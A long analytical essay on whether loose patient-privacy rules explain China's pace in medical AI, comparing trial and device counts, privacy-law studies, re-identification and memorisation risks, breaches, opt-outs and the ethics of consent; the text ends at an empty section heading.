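A much more dramatic comparison comes from a LinkedIn post by Olivier Elemento, who directs a precision-medicine institute at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. He reported that China registered 802 new AI trials in 2025, compared with 123 in the US. Elemento searched the World Health Organization's trial platform, which combines more than 20 registries, for "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "AI". His post, which the website OncoDaily reprinted as *Olivier Elemento*, did not say whether anyone had checked the results. The search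 could have included trials of aromatase inhibitors, a common type of breast-cancer drug also abbreviated as "AI", and trials that use AI only to analyse their data.

Kwon (2025), in *Beyond the Growth*, searched the same platform in June 2025, but only the field that describes the treatment or test. After screening 648 entries, Kwon kept 596 from around the world, dating back to 2011, which is fewer than Elemento counted for China in a single year. A year's growth can't explain the difference, because Kwon found only 159 new trials worldwide in 2024. Elemento's broader search probably explains most of it, since Kwon's would miss a trial that mentions AI only in its title. Kwon's count also relied on a single screener. The figure of 802 therefore remains unconfirmed, but China leads in both counts, by about 6.5 to 1 in Elemento's and 4 to 1 in Kwon's.

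Device rules explain part of this lead. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* reports that China has required clinical trial data since 2015 for software that uses AI to detect or diagnose disease. *Approval of AI-Based Medical Devices in China From 2020 to 2025* (Zhang and Yan, 2026) found that 116 of the 123 AI devices in China's highest risk class had gone through trials. In the US, 96% of the devices on the FDA's AI list came through the 510(k) procedure, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. This procedure requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which often takes no new trial. A Chinese company may therefore have to register a trial of a nodule detector that an American company could sell without a trial.

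But many Chinese trials probably have little to do with getting a product approved. Digestive diseases account for a quarter of the Chinese trials in Kwon's count but only 9 of the 154 devices that Zhang and Yan found. Hospital doctors may be running many of these trials for their own research, for example on software that spots polyps during a colonoscopy. Only 3 of the 238 Chinese trials included another country, so they also provide little evidence of how well the software would work abroad.

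Trials are a poor test of whether looser patient-data rules speed up development, because researchers can ask the participants for consent. Looser rules on old records would mainly help a company train its model, which it has normally done before the trial starts.

The US had authorised about eight times as many AI devices as China by mid-2025, and its list had grown to 1,614 by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Part of the gap exists because the American list goes back to 1995, while China approved its first AI device in 2020. But the US also authorised more new devices in 2024, 253 to China's 45. *Artificial intelligence in Chinese healthcare* identifies seven devices approved in both countries, typically 8 to 14 months earlier in the US.

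These counts have gaps too. The FDA finds devices by searching public summaries for AI terms and warns that its list is "not a comprehensive resource", as IntuitionLabs notes. Europe has no official total because private certification bodies approve most devices there. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* cites more than 240 devices by 2020, but that figure is too old for a fair comparison. Authorisation is also weak evidence that a device helps patients. Among the FDA's AI devices with clinical studies, only 2.4% had data from randomised trials, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field.

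Companies often seek approval at home first, so a third country's device list allows a more neutral comparison. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* counts three times as many American devices as Chinese ones in Australia. France, Germany and Sweden together also have more than China. The numbers are small, though, and a Chinese company with a large home market may have little reason to apply there.

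Approval doesn't mean that hospitals use a product. Zhang and Yan report a claim by United Imaging, a Chinese manufacturer, that more than 2,000 hospitals have its nodule detector, which would be about 5% of China's hospitals. In the US, some of the most popular tools are not on the FDA's list. Stanford HAI reports that software that writes a doctor's notes from the conversation with the patient was widely adopted in 2025. Physicians in several hospital systems reported spending up to 83% less time on notes. This software generally relies on language models, and The Medical Futurist found no device on the list that did.

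Model quality would be the most direct measure of a lead, but developers test their models on different patients and tasks. Nearly half of clinical AI studies use simulated cases, according to Stanford HAI. To compare a Chinese nodule detector with an American one, a hospital would have to run both on the same scans, preferably in a country that had supplied training data to neither.

### Chinese companies with government data

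*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that access to data speeds up development. It studies Chinese facial recognition companies that police departments hire to analyse video from street cameras. A company can then use the video, or a model trained on it, to build products for shops and other private customers.

Beraja and colleagues matched 7,837 companies to nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and to official records of new software. They classed a police contract as data-rich if the area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median when the police awarded it. They then compared the number of commercial products each company released before and after its first police contract. In slightly simplified notation, their model is:

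y_it = Σ_k β_k × P_kit × Data_i + Σ_k δ_k × P_kit + α_t + γ_i + ε_it

- *y_it* is the number of commercial products that company *i* has released by half-year *t*.
- *P_kit* is 1 if the company is *k* half-years away from its first police contract, and 0 otherwise.
- *Data_i* is 1 if that contract was data-rich, and 0 if it was data-poor.
- *δ_k* is the change that goes with a data-poor contract, and *β_k* is the additional change that goes with a data-rich one.
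- *α_t* removes changes that affected every company at the same time, *γ_i* removes permanent differences between companies, and *ε_it* is the remaining error.

After three years, a data-rich contract had led to about 1.9 more commercial products than a data-poor one (standard error 0.55, 95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9), an increase of 20.2% over the pre-contract level. Companies with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more products for government, so police work did not crowd out their commercial work.

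By the same estimates, companies produced about 5.8 more commercial products after winning a data-poor contract. Winning any police contract was therefore associated with a much larger increase than getting extra data was, although some of those companies would probably have grown anyway.

Companies that won data-rich contracts were older and had more capital than the comparison group. But the two groups' output had followed similar trends before their first contracts, and the result held when Beraja and colleagues adjusted for those differences, counted only major releases, or left out contracts from Beijing and Shanghai.

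The researchers could not observe how much data each company received, so they used the number of cameras as a proxy. The program that sorted software by type of customer was right only 72% of the time. The number of products is also an imperfect measure of progress, since a company could release several mediocre ones.

Medicine resembles this case in that Chinese public hospitals hold large collections of records for which developers have no good private substitute. But the study measures the effect of receiving government data. It can't measure the effect of a weaker privacy law, because all the companies were under the same national laws. A government with strict privacy laws could also supply data, for example through the secure environments that the EU is planning.

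In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage*, Yang similarly suggests that Western governments could treat access to their data as infrastructure, like roads, without giving up basic privacy protections. The magazine also links the weakness of Western facial recognition companies to a lack of data. That may be true, but the study could not test it because it included no Western companies.

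### Privacy laws in American health care

American states have different medical privacy laws, so economists can compare what happens under each. Miller and Tucker (2008), in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, studied how these laws affected hospitals' adoption of electronic records. A law might encourage adoption by reassuring patients or discourage it by making records harder to exchange.

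On balance, state privacy laws discouraged hospitals from adopting electronic records, reducing adoption by 24%, according to INFORMS's *State Privacy Rules Reduce Electronic Medical Sharing by 24%*. In states without such laws, when one hospital adopted electronic records, a neighbouring hospital became 7% more likely to do so, presumably because the two could then exchange records. This effect disappeared in states with hospital privacy laws, according to the University of Virginia.

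In Computerwoche's *Privacy rules slow adoption of electronic medical records*, Tucker blamed the cost of adapting record systems to each state's rules, such as limits on which staff can see which information. Deven McGraw, a health privacy advocate, objected that the study used old data. That objection is stronger now that nearly all American hospitals keep electronic records. States with strict laws may also have differed in other ways that affected adoption. Even so, the result matters for AI because a hospital that went digital five years later has five fewer years of electronic records for training.

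Strict consent rules don't always have this effect. *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives* (Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues, 2016) studied health information exchanges, the networks hospitals use to share patients' records. Exchanges suffered in states that passed privacy rules without offering incentives, according to Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business. They did best in states that offered incentives and also required opt-in consent from patients, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

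Exchanges in the states that did both also reported less difficulty with patients' privacy concerns. Patients may have trusted these exchanges more. Or these states may have been more committed to exchanges from the start, which would explain both the incentives and the success.

The type of rule mattered even more for genetic testing. In *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine, and Genetic Testing*, Miller and Tucker compared three kinds of state law, using federal surveys that asked people about genetic tests for cancer risk. MIT News' *How privacy policies affect genetic testing* gives the effects relative to an average testing rate of 0.54%:

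| What the state law does | Change in testing | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gives patients control over further disclosure of their data | +83% | 0.99% |
| Tells patients about the privacy risks and asks them to consent, with no further control | −69% | 0.17% |
| Bars insurers and employers from using the data against patients | Negligible | About 0.54% |

The surveys covered 81,543 people, but at the average rate only about 440 would have had a test, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The results apply to tests in hospitals, and people who buy home kits may behave differently. The study measured patients' willingness to be tested, which affects how much genetic data exists but not how easily a developer can get it.

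These results make it hard to rank countries on a single scale from loose to strict. Under China's separate consent, patients learn about a specific use of their data, which might deter some, but they can also refuse a named company, which might reassure others. Miller and Tucker's results can't show which effect would be stronger in a Chinese hospital.

### The GDPR and research on medical AI

Research on the GDPR, mostly outside medicine, has also found drawbacks. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) found that about a third of apps left Google's app store after the law took effect and that the number of new apps fell by half. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng, 2024) compared European companies with similar American ones and estimated that the GDPR led the European companies to store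 26% less data and do 15% less computing.

Phone apps have little in common with nodule detectors, and European law already gave health data special protection before the GDPR. Finnish registry permits dropped after Finland's own 2019 law, not after the GDPR. This suggests that the details of a national permit system may affect medical research more than the GDPR's general principles do.

Recent work on medical AI itself is mostly descriptive. Hyland compared case studies of American and Chinese tools for diagnosis and genomics. Case studies can show how developers got their data, but not how many tools would exist under different laws.

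China's privacy law, the PIPL, allows a rough test of whether loose rules were the main cause of growth in the country's AI device approvals. If they were, a much stricter law should eventually have slowed that growth. China approved 16 AI devices in 2021, the year the law took effect, and then 26, 38 and 45 in the next three years, according to Zhang and Yan. Approvals slowed to 20 in the first half of 2025. But a device takes years to develop, so many of those approved after 2021 probably used older data, and light enforcement may have reduced the law's effect.

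### Other explanations for China's pace

The Chinese government has spent heavily on the industry. Schuerger and colleagues report that a state bank provided $1.5 billion to the genetics company BGI in 2010, and that the government launched a 15-year, $9.2 billion precision medicine programme in 2016. Both mainly support genomics, so they explain less about the development of software that reads scans.

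A shortage of doctors explains that software better. Infervision's founder has said that China has 80,000 radiologists for 1.4 billion scans a year, which is 17,500 scans each, or about 70 per working day. He has a product to sell, but hospitals with even roughly that workload would want help under any privacy law. Nodule detectors are the most common type of AI device in China, with 14 approvals. Large hospitals also make it easier to find enough patients for a trial.

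Device regulation has both slowed and helped Chinese companies. Required trials make approval expensive. But in March 2020 the regulator issued special guidelines for software that detects pneumonia on CT scans, and in April 2021 it approved the first products, from Deepwise and Infervision. *Spatiotemporal evolution of innovation collaboration networks in China's AI medical device industry* credits the guidelines with speeding up the process. Rules from 2021 put some lower-risk software in a class that seldom needs a trial, and this class made up 35% of approvals in the first half of 2025. In 2022 the regulator also widened the types of data that developers could use and shortened processing times.

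China also gets a larger share of its priority products to market. By June 2025 it had approved 361 devices with "innovative" status, or 58.1% of those that had received it, according to *Comparison of innovative medical devices between China and the United States*. The US had authorised 160 "breakthrough" devices, or 13.6%. These figures cover all medical devices, including products such as heart implants. The FDA can also grant the status early in a product's development, so many of the American devices may still be in development.

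Payment rules are too recent to explain much of the growth in trials and approvals so far. In December 2025 China's health insurance authority included AI-assisted diagnosis in its pricing framework for pathology, according to IANS's *Ethical issues on data compliance loom as China's healthcare leans on AI* (2026). This could encourage hospitals to use such software, but it came after that growth.

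Differences between Chinese companies also suggest that access to data is not enough. In 2017 the government named Tencent to its "National AI Team", which gave the company access to regional data for medical imaging. Yet by June 2025 Tencent's health business had 3 approved AI devices, while Infervision, a much smaller company, had 14. Schuerger and colleagues report that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent all had trouble getting approval, while smaller companies did better because they concentrated on medical AI. However, Zhang and Yan list access to good data through leading hospitals among the likely reasons for the top companies' success, along with technical and regulatory expertise and venture capital.

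### Other explanations for American strength

American companies have more money. Stanford HAI's 2025 index put private investment in AI of all kinds at $109.1 billion in the US in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. They can also buy advanced chips that US export controls keep from Chinese companies. Computing power matters most for language models that answer doctors' questions or write their notes, and less for nodule detectors, which are usually much smaller.

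The US also has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, according to Stanford HAI. But the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year, so this advantage may shrink.

Crediting the American lead in devices to HIPAA's looser rules on de-identified records would reverse the usual argument but be just as premature. Easier device approval, investment and an earlier start could also have produced that lead.

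### Which version of the argument survives

The evidence supports a modest version of the argument, that access to data helps developers make some products. The facial recognition study is good evidence for the general mechanism. In medicine, the benefit is probably greatest for software such as PANDA, which needs many confirmed cases of an uncommon disease.

Little evidence supports the claim that loose privacy law is the main cause of a Chinese lead. China leads in trials but not in authorised devices, and its trial requirements, doctor shortage and state support are all plausible reasons for its growth. Privacy law does make some difference, since US state privacy laws slowed the spread of electronic records and Finland's permit law appears to have reduced registry research.

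China's August 2026 guidelines on imaging research may allow a better test. If some ethics committees interpret the consent requirement for old scans more leniently than others, economists could compare how many models similar hospitals and their partners develop over the next few years. They would have to account for the possibility that hospitals keen on AI choose the more lenient interpretation.

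## What weak governance costs patients, and what strict governance costs them

Weak protection can harm patients whether or not it speeds up development. Much of the best evidence of this harm comes from Britain and the US, partly because reporters, courts and regulators there make failures public. Strict rules also harm patients, but these patients are harder to count because most will never know that a better tool could have helped them.

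### Use without patients' knowledge

In 2025 NHS England, which runs England's public health service, paused an AI project called Foresight. Like Epic's Comet, the model learns from past medical events to predict the next one. Researchers at two London universities were training it in a secure environment on de-identified records of about 57 million people, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. The records included data that NHS England had collected from general practitioners (GPs) for Covid-19 research. Two doctors' bodies, the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), said they had not known about this use, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. The RCGP (2025) wanted to be sure that nobody was using patients' data "beyond its scope".

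The dispute was about what the data was used for, and nobody reported a leak. NHS England described Foresight as a way to predict health outcomes after the pandemic, which is arguably Covid research. The campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator. The group had found only one line about the work in a public register from 2020, although the project began in 2023. In July 2026 NHS England still listed Foresight as paused.

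A similar argument followed in 2026, when the government cleared the way for UK Biobank to receive its volunteers' GP records. In *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026), medConfidential objected that NHS England had promised to use those records only for the pandemic. But the volunteers had agreed to let UK Biobank follow their health through their records.

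In an earlier and clearer British case, the ICO found in 2017 that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken data protection law by giving Google's DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app for kidney injury. In the US, the patients in *Dinerstein* and Project Nightingale also learned of the transfers only afterwards. Epic did not have to ask the patients whose histories were used to train Comet.

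### How a few facts identify a patient

An outsider can re-identify someone by matching what they already know about that person to a record without a name. UK Biobank has 500,000 volunteers, whose birth dates span about 34 years. Sex and birth month and year divide them into roughly 800 groups of about 600 people. If the outsider also knows that the person had an operation that one volunteer in 100 has had, about six candidates remain, and knowing the month of the operation will usually narrow them to one.

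The files that sellers offered on Alibaba's site in April 2026 could include sex, month of birth, lifestyle habits and socioeconomic status, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*. The data minister, Murray (2026), stressed in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* that the files had no names or addresses, but someone who knows a volunteer well may be able to identify them without either.

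In March 2026, the *Guardian* showed that de-identified health data can be traced back to a person. It had found that researchers had repeatedly uploaded UK Biobank data by accident to the code-sharing site GitHub, including one file with diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, a volunteer gave a reporter some personal health details, which the newspaper checked against the data. *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, by Rocher and Morley, points out that two easily known facts were enough to find the right record.

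Success rates vary enormously with how much detail a file contains:

- Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye estimated in 2019 that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.
- In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought a file of hospital stays from Washington State for $50. She took 81 newspaper stories about people who had gone to hospital and matched 35 of them, or 43%, to a single record.
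- Researchers working with HHS tried to match about 15,000 records that met HIPAA's standard to commercial data. They correctly identified two people, or 0.013%.

Washington's file was more detailed than HIPAA's Safe Harbor list allows, and the state did not have to follow HIPAA when it sold the file. The low rate in the HHS test is therefore good evidence that careful de-identification works against an outsider with ordinary marketing data. It is weaker evidence that de-identification works against a relative, an employer or a technology company, who may know much more.

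In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, Collins (2026) told UK Biobank's volunteers that there was no evidence in 14 years of anyone being identified against their will. There are reasons for caution, since Collins runs UK Biobank and anyone who identified a volunteer would have reason to keep quiet. But 14 years without a known case suggests that such identifications are uncommon.

### Models that repeat their training records

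A model can also reveal records from its training data. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest tests of this. The team trained language models to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. The models reproduced 3,192 items of the kind HIPAA protects. The team also read 200 outputs and found other potentially sensitive details, such as diagnoses and family relationships, in 98 of them.

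Up to 87% of the content that medical models had memorised from general medical texts survived further training on a new task. Larger models memorised more. Longer prompts drew out more of the memorised content, so an attacker who already has part of a record is best placed to get the rest.

Models that learn from medical codes, as Comet does, seem to leak less patient data. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model by having it continue patients' histories, and counted a diagnosis as predicted if it appeared in more than 30% of the continuations. Given only age and sex, the model never predicted a sensitive diagnosis. Given the first 50 codes of each record, it predicted a mental health condition for 202 patients and was correct for 72% of them.

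Some of these predictions reflect general medical knowledge. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a blood result that is common in people with HIV. But it also predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old from little more than a history of falls and a short emergency visit, and it might have memorized that patient's record.

*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell memorisation from medical inference. The team trained a model on 228,508 patients and gave each one a random label, A or B. Nothing else in a patient's history could predict the label, so a model that guessed it better than chance must have memorised something. The AUC was 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500, which is chance, for others. When the team deliberately overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, the model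 recovered their labels almost perfectly.

They also tested a model without the labels on 600 people with depression, half of whom were in the training data. The prompts left out the diagnosis and were just long enough to be unique. The model predicted depression in 16.4% of continuations for the training patients and 16.8% for the others, so it was no more likely to reveal the diagnosis of a patient whose data it had been trained on.

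These results suggest that the risk is highest for models trained on doctors' notes, and for models trained too long on too few patients. A small company's model trained on one hospital's notes could leak more than Epic's model, which is trained on millions of coded histories.

### Breaches and discrimination

The largest known leaks of medical records have come from ordinary record and billing systems unconnected to AI. In 2024 hackers attacked Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, and exposed data on about 190 million people. A smaller breach at Baylor Genetics, a genetic testing company, affected 2.8 million people (Fadilpašić, 2026, *2.8 million people affected by data breach at Baylor Genetics*). NHS trusts have investigated 2,914 breaches since 2021 and referred only 409 to the ICO (International Business Times UK, 2026, *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only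 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases*). Trusts can deal with low-risk breaches themselves, so they did not necessarily hide the rest.

Europe's stricter law has not prevented serious breaches either. Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, held records on tens of thousands of people. In 2020 a hacker who had stolen them emailed patients and threatened to publish their therapists' notes unless they paid.

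Training AI adds to this risk mainly by creating more copies of the data, each of which someone has to protect. Breaches are hard to compare across countries because HHS publishes reported breaches that affect 500 or more people, while China has no comparable public list. Counts of known breaches may therefore make the US look worse than it is.

People can lose a job or insurance because of their medical information, even without a leak. American law bars health insurers and most employers from using genetic information, but the ban does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. In the Chinese city of Foshan, the civil service rejected three applicants in 2009 because they carried a gene for thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and the courts upheld the decision.

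Software can also discriminate by itself. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Science* that a widely used American algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. It used predicted spending to estimate illness, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones. Correcting the error would have raised the Black share of patients picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Tighter privacy rules would not have prevented the error, and they might have stopped the researchers from finding it by denying them the patient records they needed.

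### Coerced collection in Xinjiang and Tibet

The most serious allegations concern Xinjiang and Tibet, where many of China's Uyghur and Tibetan minorities live. According to research by Human Rights Watch and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which Schuerger and colleagues cite, Chinese government programmes have collected DNA, blood types, fingerprints, and face and iris scans from millions of people without informed consent. In 2017 Human Rights Watch reported that officials in Xinjiang were collecting DNA and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65 through free health checks. In 2022 it reported mass DNA collection in Tibet.

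Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, has spent years asking scientific journals to investigate papers that used such samples. By 2020 he had compiled a file of about 80 papers on DNA fingerprinting in China. Retraction Watch (2020) reported that a study of Chinese ethnic minorities had been withdrawn and that its author admitted no ethics committee had approved it, although the paper said one had. The journal *Human Genetics* withdrew another paper in December 2021 because of doubts about consent, according to The Intercept (2021). In February 2024 one journal retracted 18 papers that Moreau had questioned, according to Pesquisa FAPESP.

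One of Moreau's warning signs was that researchers in a study of Tibetans had blotted blood onto cards, a method that police forces favour (extracts from a *Nature* feature in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Unethical studies on Chinese minority groups are being retracted*).

Most of these papers are about forensic genetics. Radio Free Asia's *Retracted study was based on unethically collected Uyghur DNA samples, experts contend* reports that a retracted 2019 study of Uyghur DNA suggested its results might provide leads for the police. At least one retracted paper was about public health. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Retraction of XPCC Study by Prominent Medical Journal* describes how the group's complaint led *BMC Public Health* to withdraw a study connected with the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation.

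There is no public evidence that Chinese medical AI companies trained models on coerced samples. But the retractions show that a paper's statement about ethics approval can be false, which matters to any developer who downloads published data. The retractions also suggest that China's consent rules do little to restrain its security services.

American authorities have misused medical samples too, on a far smaller scale. Texas kept newborn babies' blood samples without their parents' consent and gave about 800 to a military laboratory that was building a forensic DNA database. After parents sued, the state agreed in 2009 to destroy more than 5 million samples, a result Uyghurs have no realistic way to get through a lawsuit.

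### How patients respond when they feel misused

Patients who distrust a project can often withhold their data. In England about 1.5 million people opted out over care.data, a planned national database of GP records, and the government abandoned it in 2016. In May 2021 the government announced another central GP database. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) shows that 1.34 million people opted out in June alone. The government postponed the project.

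The opt-out rate has not fallen since. NHS England counted 3.6 million opt-outs in November 2024, and Rocher and Morley give a slightly higher rate in 2026. The Foresight dispute happened between those dates, so it must have had little effect on opt-outs.

Since January 2025, public health insurers in Germany have created an electronic record for every member who does not object. The only figures on how many people have objected come from surveys. In a survey by the federal privacy commissioner, 7% said they had objected, according to Projekt 29. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) surveyed 1,000 insured people who knew about the record, and 9% said they had objected or deleted theirs.

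| Place and date | What people refused | Share |
|---|---|---|
| England, end of May 2021 | Use for research and planning | 2.77% |
| England, end of June 2021 | Use for research and planning | 4.97% |
| England, November 2024 | Use for research and planning | 5.40% |
| England, 2026 | Use for research and planning | 5.58% |
| Germany, surveys since 2025 | Having an electronic record at all | 7–9% |

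At England's opt-out rate, the company that wants 500,000 chest scans would lose about 28,000 of them. In the scaling formula with b = 0.3, that loss would raise the reducible error by less than 2%. medConfidential (2026) is therefore probably right that opt-outs at this level have no material effect on most research.

A bigger concern is that the remaining patients may be unrepresentative. In June 2021, 6.37% of people in their thirties had opted out, compared with 1.38% of children under ten. The rate was 2.31% in Doncaster and 11.35% in Oldham. Researchers can't fully correct for these differences, because opting out also removes the data showing how those people differ from everyone else. Rocher and Morley note that ethnic minorities are among the groups least willing to share data and most likely to suffer from poorly targeted models.

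Tazare and colleagues use a rare cancer to illustrate how opt-outs reduce a study's precision. Suppose a study of 10 million adults had an 80% chance of detecting a certain rise in cases. That chance would fall to 78% if 5% of people opted out at random, and to 71% if 20% did. If people with anxiety and people with the cancer were both more likely to opt out, the study could also find a false link between the two.

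Opting out is not always a sign of distrust. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports that 64% of survey respondents who said they had opted out were confident that the NHS protects data well, against 52% of all respondents. It also reports that 41% of people comfortable with the use of their own data said they had opted out. That is hard to reconcile with an official opt-out rate below 6%, so many respondents may have misunderstood the question. The sudden rise in opt-outs in June 2021 is better evidence that patients react to particular projects.

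The EU's opt-out could produce uneven data for another reason. *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026) states that a patient's choice applies in the country that provided the care and does not automatically carry over to others. Someone treated in Belgium and France might have to opt out twice. The drug industry federation EFPIA (2024) warned that opt-outs could make European data fragmented and biased.

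### What patients lose when data go unused

Asking for consent can bias data much more than letting people opt out. Tu and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2004 that when a Canadian stroke registry had to ask each patient for consent, only 39% took part in its first phase and 51% in its second. Of the participants, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of the patients who did not take part. A model trained on the participants' data would have badly underestimated the risk of dying in hospital after a stroke.

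American researchers had a similar experience with HIPAA. A Michigan hospital used to telephone heart patients for permission to follow up on their health, and 96% agreed. After HIPAA took effect, it asked patients in writing instead, and only 34% agreed. In a 2007 survey of 1,527 American epidemiologists, about two-thirds said the law had made research considerably harder, while only a quarter thought it had greatly improved confidentiality. The epidemiologists had to do the extra paperwork, which may have influenced their opinions, but the Michigan figures support them.

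*From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data* describes how Radboudumc, a Dutch university hospital, began asking patients for permission to reuse their medical data instead of assuming they agreed. The change proved feasible, but about 85% of the hospital's patients already used an online portal, far more than at other Dutch hospitals, and the researchers still worried about bias.

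Rules have also blocked or delayed international studies. After the GDPR took effect, Finland's public health institute stopped sending data to an American-led study of diabetes. Three federations of European academies reported in 2021 that data-transfer problems had affected more than 5,000 joint projects with American institutions in 2019, though "affected" could mean anything from extra paperwork to cancellation. Finland's own permit law probably also reduced registry research, as Brück and colleagues found.

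Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many patients such delays harm. *The Other Side of the Coin* (Jones, Laurie and colleagues, 2017) linked unused health data to thousands of deaths, but its cases had many causes besides privacy law. PANDA gives a rough sense of scale. It found 43 early pancreatic cancers in about 21 months, so delaying a screening programme of that size by a year would mean about 25 fewer early diagnoses by the software. Doctors would have found some of those cancers anyway, and it is not yet clear how many of the patients will live longer.

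How much patients lose from the pause in Foresight is even less certain. The model could identify early interventions that save lives, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*. But medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says the project's preprint contains no evidence of success. Researchers cannot test the model's benefits while the project is paused.

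Strict rules also make it harder to find out whether a tool works for everyone. *The European Health Data Space* points out that AI tools need large and diverse data for proper validation. If a hospital can't test a nodule detector on its own patients' scans, it may learn about a weakness only after the software has missed cancers.

These losses can also be reduced without weakening protection. *Developing a Data Trust Model (Not Only) for Sleep Research* attributes the barriers to secondary use in Germany to the lack of a clear procedure that fits into routine care and spares researchers complicated legal negotiations, rather than to patients' unwillingness.

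### Consent, duty and fair return

People who accept all this evidence still disagree about what patients are owed. One view is that consent is a right, so using records without it wrongs patients even if nobody is harmed. Thomas Ploug, a Danish philosopher, defends consent in *In Defence of Informed Consent for Health Record Research* (2020). He rejects the claims that research without consent is harmless and that asking for it makes the data too biased to use. On this view, Foresight's secure environment was irrelevant because patients had not agreed to the project.

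Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian argued in 2016 that patients instead have a duty to share their records. They relied on the duty of easy rescue, which holds that someone who can save a drowning child just by getting their clothes wet ought to do so. They reasoned that if de-identified records can save lives at very little risk to patients, patients ought to contribute them, and researchers need not ask each patient for permission.

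This argument depends on the risk being small, so it is fairly convincing for properly de-identified chest scans but much weaker for whole genomes or a therapist's notes. It also depends on the resulting model being likely to help patients, and many never do.

European countries already impose a similar duty for cancer. Doctors in the German state of Saxony must report every case to a registry, and a patient's objection only limits the use of directly identifiable data, according to *A user-driven consent platform for health data sharing in digital health applications*.

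Others care more about who benefits. Strain, who chairs the BMA's board of science, warns in *AI, private platforms, and the risk to NHS data sovereignty* that the NHS could become a "publicly funded data generator" for private companies. In *Ethics of Using and Sharing Clinical Imaging Data for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Larson and colleagues at Stanford treat scans as a public good once they have been used for the patient's care. Developers could use them without individual consent and profit from what they build, but hospitals should not sell the scans for profit, least of all through exclusive deals. By this standard, the company could sell its nodule detector, but Memorial Sloan Kettering's exclusive deal with Paige.AI would be wrong.

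Individual consent can't settle harms to groups, because research can hurt members who never gave a sample. Members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood for research that they understood to be about diabetes. Scientists also used it to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins, and the research on origins contradicted the tribe's own history. Arizona State University paid $700,000 in 2010 to settle the dispute. UK Biobank's volunteers agreed to wide research use of their data, but Rocher and Morley recall that in 2024 a team promoting racist pseudoscience was filmed claiming to have obtained it.

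The positions conflict less in practice than in theory. A system could use low-risk records without asking patients, provided that it told them, let them refuse, returned some of the benefit to them and kept its promises afterwards. *Ethical and social reflections on the proposed European Health Data Space* warns that biobanks could lose participants' trust if the law made them share data beyond what people had agreed to. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, conclude from the UK Biobank leak that oversight must continue after researchers get access.

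### Does competition justify looser rules?

Schuerger and colleagues argue that the country that leads in medical AI could gain economically and set standards for everyone else. Although Rocher and Morley want stronger protection, they worry that if Britain can't offer developers good data, its hospitals may come to depend on foreign models that suit British patients less well. This is a better reason to care about competition than national prestige, because it concerns the quality of care.

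But if every country loosens its rules in response to the others, none gains on the others. If China, the US and the EU all doubled their developers' usable data, each would cut its models' reducible error by about 19%, assuming b = 0.3. Patients everywhere would get somewhat better models and face somewhat more risk. The better care might justify that risk, but competition would not be a further reason to loosen the rules.

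A country that loosens its data rules unilaterally may not help its own companies much. Noyb founder Max Schrems argues that the EU Council's plan for AI would mainly benefit American technology giants, because most European companies have less data and capital. His argument is about personal data in general, but it applies to medicine wherever foreign developers can use the same data on the same terms.

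There is little sign so far of a race to weaken protection of patient data. China has tightened its rules since 2021, though many commentators abroad kept describing them as loose. A mistaken belief that a rival has weaker rules could still start such a race.

Loosening rules can also backfire, as happened with care.data in England. A government that wants to help developers can start with safer measures, such as paying for data labelling, setting common formats and hiring enough staff to decide permits on time.

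## Ways to train on patient data while protecting patients

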